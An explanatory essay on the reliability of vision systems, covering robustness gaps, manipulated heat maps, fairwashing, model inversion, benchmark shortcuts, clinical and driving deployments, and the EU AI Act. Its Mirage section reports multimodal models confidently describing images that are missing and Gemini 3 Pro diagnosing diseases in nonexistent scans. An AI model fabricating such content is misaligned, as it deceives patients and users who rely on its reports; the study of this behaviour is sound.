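In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored each class by the average size of change that a model is guaranteed to withstand. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. They conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes, but their figures also show that in these models the weakest class tends to score higher and relative inequality tends to be lower. The weakest class in the model with the highest average score scored 0.335, higher than the strongest class in the model with the smallest gap, which scored 0.158.

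These scores also depend on how confident a network is. The same two models had average scores of 0.526 and 0.105, although their robust accuracies on RobustBench were fairly close, at 78.8% and 73.7%. Higher confidence enlarges every score and therefore the gaps between them, which may account for part of the trend.

### Groups whose images are easier to attack

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of people even though an attacker can change its answers more easily for one of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. In their illustration, one classifier gets every point right, but an attacker can change its answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A second classifier also gets every point right, and the attacker succeeds on 30% of each group, so equal robustness need not reduce accuracy.

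Researchers tested networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed in itself. The photographs came from UTKFace, a dataset with labels for race and gender. In every network, images labelled "black" and images of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust than other images. Images labelled "asian" were more robust. The networks had ordinary training, so adversarial training did not cause these differences.

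The sizes of the differences are uncertain because nobody can compute the exact distance from an image to the nearest border in a deep network. Nanda and colleagues estimated it with attacks, which overestimate the distance, and with randomised smoothing, which underestimates it. They checked both methods against a simple model with known distances. The attacks correctly showed whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and smoothing did so in 101. The measure also counts misclassified images as not robust, so lower accuracy for a group can look like lower robustness.

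Adding a penalty for unequal robustness during training reduced the bias, but Nanda and colleagues leave the choice of remedy to each application's developers and the people it affects.

### Clearer gradients in robust networks

The gradient map of an ordinary network often looks like scattered dots. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines of objects more closely. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) shows the same tendency in face recognition networks, whose gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth after adversarial training.

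Srinivas and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why people can recognise patterns in the gradients of robust networks. Most small changes to a photograph produce something no camera would record, such as a face covered in faint static. A network that ignores these changes has almost no gradient in their direction. Its gradient therefore points mostly towards changes that would produce another realistic picture, and people can recognise those changes.

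Adversarial training produces a network whose gradient maps are clearer and therefore more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. For both this network and an ordinary one, the gradient gives the exact rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The ordinary network responds to patterns that people cannot see, so its noisy map is accurate. If a hospital has already installed an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network's map cannot explain it, because the two networks are different. A robust network may also rely on a hospital's tag in the image, because small changes to the pixels cannot erase the tag.

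Adversarial training may make gradient explanations more faithful for larger changes to an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018) that it reduces the curvature of the loss around an image. The gradient then approximates changes in the loss well over a greater distance.

### Changing the heat map but not the answer

Sharp curvature also lets an attacker manipulate explanations. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images so slightly that people would not notice. The networks' predictions stayed the same, but the heat maps changed greatly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went further in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019) by making the map match a target of their choice. Their attack looks for a small change δ that minimises

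‖h(x + δ) − h*‖² + γ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here h is the heat map, h* is the target map and f is the network's output. The first term pulls the heat map towards the target, the second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them.

This is possible because a score can stay almost level while its slope changes direction. Suppose a model has two inputs and the score

S(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100x₂)

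The gradient is (1, cos(100x₂)). At x₂ = 0 it is (1, 1), so both inputs seem equally important. If x₂ rises by 0.0157, or about four of the 255 steps in a pixel's range, the gradient becomes (1, 0) and the second input seems irrelevant, even though the score has risen by only 0.01.

The gradient can change by at most the distance moved times the greatest curvature along the path. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp bends in a network with smooth curves, which made its maps harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad has a similar effect. In the example, averaging over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a gradient of almost exactly (1, 0) everywhere. But the new map describes a smoothed version of the model and omits the real model's ripples.

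A robustness certificate guarantees the predicted class but not the heat map, so it does not solve this problem. Adversarial training tends to reduce curvature, which may help, but it gives no guarantee for a particular image.

### Making an unfair model look fair

A supplier who controls the model can mislead an auditor without altering any images. One way is "fairwashing", which means explaining an unfair model with a simpler model that imitates it but looks fairer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey that covers many kinds of data, describes work on fairwashing by Aïvodji and colleagues.

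Suppose a program that rates video interviews shortlists 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A simple set of rules that shortlists 250 of each could disagree with the program about only 100 people. The supplier could truthfully claim that the rules match 90% of the program's decisions, even though the rules hide the 20-point gap between the shortlisting rates for men and women.

Slack and colleagues (2020) deceived LIME and SHAP in another way. Both methods explain a model by running it on altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. The researchers built a model that applied a discriminatory rule to real people but a harmless rule to inputs it recognised as altered, so the explanations described the harmless rule. The researchers used tables of personal data, but the copies of an image that LIME makes by hiding patches should also be easy to recognise.

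Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no post hoc explanation can certify that a model uses the same reasoning for every group unless the auditor makes assumptions about what causes what. Explanations can still reveal a bias that nobody has tried to hide. Fairwashing also leaves the program's real decisions unchanged, so an auditor who counted them would find the 300 men and 200 women.

Explanations can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022) that simple models built to explain a complex one matched its predictions significantly better for some groups than for others. One likely reason is that a simple model fitted to match the complex one on average follows it more closely for the larger group. The study used tabular data, so the result may not hold for heat maps. Popoola and Sheppard add that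 equally accurate explanations may be harder for some groups to understand or act on, a difference that no existing measure captures.

### Whether explanations make bias easier to remove

A common argument for interpretable models is that engineers can remove a bias once they see it. The best evidence for this comes from studies of shortcuts inside a network. Joseph and colleagues improved CLIP's results on Waterbirds by suppressing chosen internal features, although they could steer only a small share of the model's features.

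Many successful corrections needed no explanation. After Gender Shades published error rates but not the reasons for them, companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Retraining the last layer works on Waterbirds without heat maps if engineers know which group each image belongs to.

An explanation may also point to the wrong cause, as when heat maps highlighted a hospital tag that the network ignored. If a gap in error rates between groups comes from wrong labels or too few images of one group, there may be no misleading cue to remove. Explanations are therefore most useful when engineers already suspect a cue, and they still need error rates for each group to know whether a correction worked.

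### Privacy as a further aim

Robustness can also conflict with the privacy of people in the training images. In a model inversion attack, someone with a network's weights uses an image generator to reconstruct a recognisable face of a person in the training set. Smith and colleagues tested defences and found that many had looked effective only because earlier tests used one fixed attack. When the attacks were adapted to the defences, the share of reconstructions that a separate network identified as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for one defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another.

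Under the stronger attacks, leakage of training images closely followed adversarial robustness. The researchers fitted a formula to undefended networks and three defences, using only their accuracy with and without adversarial attacks. It predicted the leakage of other defences and training methods with a pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They also tested a network that its developers had deliberately made less robust. Only 5.8% of reconstructions from it succeeded, compared with 96.9% for an undefended network, although its accuracy without adversarial attacks was almost the same (94.1% against 94.3%). This network is an experimental tool, not a practical defence, but the result suggests that giving up robustness can itself protect the training images.

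The results for adversarially trained networks depend heavily on which network judges the reconstructions. For one such network, a standard judge recognised 43.0% of the faces, while an adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of the same images. The second judge may be better at recognising visible facial features, or it may be biased towards images from networks that resemble it. The figure of 0.74 comes from tests with the adversarially trained judge, and the standard judge gave 0.655.

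Robust networks may leak more because their gradients trace faces clearly, which should help an attacker reconstruct them. But a direct measure of how well the gradients matched the generator's images predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the networks left out of the fit. The link between privacy and robustness has therefore been observed in face recognition networks without an established cause, and a defence may still be able to protect privacy without reducing robustness.

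## From benchmark scores to reliability in use

Suppliers usually present a vision system with a test result, such as 94% accuracy. To conclude from that score that the system will be reliable in a clinic or a car, a buyer has to accept five premises:

1. **The score measures seeing.** The system got its answers from the images.
2. **The test resembles the setting.** Images and working conditions in use are like those in the test.
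3. **The metric tracks harm.** A better score means fewer or less serious injuries and injustices.
4. **People use the output as intended.** Staff respond to it in the way the designers assumed.
5. **Performance lasts.** The system still works as well years after the test.

If one of these is false, the system may still be reliable, but the score is no longer good evidence of it.

### Answers without images

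Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading multimodal models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they achieved with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

Luck accounts for part of this, because the ratio does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

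They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, but the model was not better than radiologists at reading X-rays, because it could not see them. It had learned patterns in this particular benchmark that made a high score possible without the images.

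The models also confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, on average, when Asadi and colleagues asked about missing images in 20 subject areas. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. In the abstention tests described earlier, however, leading models usually declined to answer when the image was missing, so the wording of the request probably matters a great deal. When asked to diagnose several kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it found nothing wrong. Heart attack and melanoma were among its most common answers. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

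A model that can answer without an image might still use the image when it has one. Because a single answer cannot show whether it did, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's replies with and without the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring images, because the question often makes the answer easy to guess. Suppose that 90% of the training questions of the form "Is there a fracture?" have the answer "yes". A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability and zero for a model that reads every X-ray perfectly. A model can therefore remove more than half of the loss without using the image. Across the paper's ten subject areas, images raised accuracy by between 1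 and 77 percentage points. A buyer can easily check how much a benchmark depends on its images by running it once with them and once without.

### An accurate eye scanner in Thai clinics

Google tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was meant to give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

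Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of the clinics using the system. The software rejected photographs below a set quality, a form of abstention meant to prevent errors. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Staff also had to upload the images to a remote server, and at one clinic with a slow connection they could screen only ten patients in two hours.

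A test set of clear photographs would not reveal any of this. If 1,000 patients seek screening and the software rejects the photographs of 200, an accuracy of 95% on the rest applies to only 800 patients. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. This solved much of the problem without changing the model.

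The software remained accurate when used on patients. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while specialists checking the same images detected 84.8%, and it was about as good as the specialists at clearing healthy patients. The network could recognise the disease in its new setting, which is only one part of a working service.

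The evidence for many COVID-19 detection systems was weaker. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new model for detecting COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies and kept 62 after checking their quality. None of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

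One common fault was the use of what VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* calls "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine collections containing copies of the same images. The same image can then end up in both the training set and the test set. If 30% of the test images are copies that a model has memorised and its accuracy on new patients is 70%, it will score 79%. Other models relied on the hospital shortcuts described earlier. Researchers produced these studies hurriedly during an emergency, so the review does not fairly represent medical products on sale. But it does show that dozens of papers can report good scores even when none of their systems is usable.

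### Rare events on the road

Most measures of object detection count errors without regard to their timing. If a car's camera records 30 frames a second and glare hides the vehicle ahead for three seconds, the software gets 90 frames wrong, but its accuracy over an hour of driving is still 99.92%. Another system could get the same score with 90 single-frame errors scattered through the hour and cause no danger, because it retains its detection of the vehicle from the previous frame.

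American investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company calls Full Self-Driving, concern failures of this kind. The software relies on cameras, and a human driver is supposed to supervise it. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars in October 2025. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

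A second investigation, into how the software handles fog, dust and sun glare, began in October 2024 after a Tesla using it struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and began an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. By then the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal, and was examining six more, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026).

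Tesla's cars have software that should detect when visibility is poor for the cameras and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA found evidence that this software can miss poor visibility or give its warning too late. In some incidents the car lost track of a vehicle in front or never detected it.

These cases show that serious failures can be concentrated in a small share of driving, where they barely affect an average. The reports do not give a crash rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many miles the cars covered in fog or glare. Human drivers also crash in those conditions, and NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion in either investigation.

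Measuring deaths directly would avoid the problem but would take a lot of driving. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, used earlier for groups with few test images, a company would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million. It would probably have changed the software several times before it finished.

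Some cars also no longer have a human supervisor on board. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. Passengers cannot brake when the cameras miss something, so crash records from supervised cars may understate the risk in these cars.

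### What people do with a match or an alert

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurred still from the shop's camera to his driving licence photograph. The police then showed a line-up that included his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had seen the theft only on video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

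The line-up added little to the evidence from the software's match. The software had searched a large collection for faces that resembled the still, and the contractor then compared those faces with her memory of the same video. An innocent man who looks like the thief is likely to be picked out both times, so an officer who treats the two matches as independent will be far too confident in the identification.

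*Arrested by AI*, an investigation that The Washington Post published in January 2025, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The count may be incomplete because police often do not disclose that they used the software, and nobody can calculate an error rate without the number of searches. Suppliers and police forces generally describe a match as a lead for further investigation, but officers in these cases treated it as much more than that. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a match or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

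On 20 October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding an empty crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

The system, made by Omnilert, sends its alerts to people for checking. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said that the process had functioned as intended. This is defensible as a description of the software, which is supposed to flag possible guns and let people decide, but the student was still held at gunpoint over an alert that staff had already cancelled.

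Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms when guns are rare. Suppose a district's cameras check a million objects a week, the software wrongly flags one harmless object in a million, and a student brings a visible gun once every four years. The district would get about 200 false alarms for each real gun. It has to design its procedures on the assumption that an alert is probably wrong, but an officer who hears "possible gun at the school" has good reason to prepare for a real gun.

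### After installation

A hospital cannot easily tell whether a model that reads scans is getting worse, because the correct diagnoses arrive late. When a breast screening programme clears a woman who has cancer, it may not find out until a doctor diagnoses her a year or two later.

A single clinic also sees few cancers. Suppose it screens 10,000 women a year, about 80 of whom have a cancer found either at screening or by a later diagnosis. If screening normally catches 80% of these cancers, chance alone can move one year's figure up or down by about nine percentage points. A real fall from 80% to 72% could be mistaken for chance variation, and the clinic would learn of it only after the follow-up period.

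Hospitals can instead monitor the images for changes, which does not require diagnoses. Kore and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They concluded that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the data, and that how well other methods worked depended heavily on the number of images. A change in the images also does not necessarily mean that the model is failing, because it may read new patients' scans just as well.

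Suppliers also change the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial product on stored mammograms (breast X-rays). The product gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers found between screening rounds, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. The update therefore improved the score mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. I know of much less evidence on how such products perform over years of ordinary use than on stored images.

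### A trial of the whole workflow

The strongest evidence that a vision system can help in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening supported by software called Transpara. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

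*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

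| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
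| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Similar numbers of healthy women were recalled in each group (772 and 765). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller, statistically non-significant difference in detection, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, so the result depended on the size of the trial.

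Interval cancers are the harder test, because they include those that screening missed. The trial recorded 12% fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed only to test whether AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more, which the upper limit of 18% narrowly rules out.

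Sensitivity rose significantly, but the increase may overstate the benefit to women. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared in a later screening round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would lead to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, which suggests that many were worth finding, but the trial has not shown that AI support reduces deaths.

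Even with these limits, a hospital can learn more from MASAI than from any test set. The women came from an ordinary screening programme, so the mammograms included whatever poor images the clinics produced. The radiologists could follow the software, overrule it or become careless because of it, and the results reflect all three. The trial measured cancer in patients instead of agreement with stored labels. The women were assigned to procedures at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the results. A hospital can learn from the comparison without knowing how the network recognises tumours.

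The trial cannot show whether the benefit came from the score, the marks or the way radiologists divided their time. It took place at four sites in one region of Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 existed by the time the interval results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that installs the newer version has to assume that the results still apply.

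*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also found that radiologists in Germany with AI support detected more cancers without recalling more women. This makes it less likely that the result from one region was due to chance. Biopsies confirmed cancer 64.5% of the time with AI support, compared with 59.2% without it. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

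### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of face recognition and software in many regulated products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the supplier measured it. The article also requires measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate. A supplier that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

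These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as identifying people by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

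The wording of Article 15 does not say which technical measure would satisfy it.

| Requirement in Article 15 | A measure that could show it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | Clean accuracy, or the share of ill patients a system finds | Whose images, and how high the figure must be |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Accuracy on blurred images or at a new hospital | Which changes, and how severe |
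| Measures against adversarial examples | Robust accuracy or certified accuracy | The attack and the perturbation budget |
| Consistent performance over its life | Repeated tests after installation | How often, and how large a fall matters |

How reliable a network appears can depend heavily on the measure used. The best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, for example, loses about 20 points of accuracy under attack, and it would lose more if the attack were allowed to change the images further. A supplier could truthfully report the network's accuracy with or without the attack.

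Some vagueness is sensible, because no single threshold would suit both a scan reader and a border gate. European standards bodies are supposed to provide the detail, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Delays in writing these standards were a main reason the European Commission gave for postponing the duties.

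Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, start from the same gap between the Act and a workable audit. They argue that an auditor needs a specific claim to check that names the system, the conditions and the lowest acceptable result, such as that a classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when noise of a stated strength affects its images. They drew up 44 requirements for such audits from 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. The practitioners mostly agreed with the requirements, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them catch more unreliable systems.

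Article 14 of the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification from certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. The rule would have helped Williams only if the second person had looked at something other than the same blurred still.
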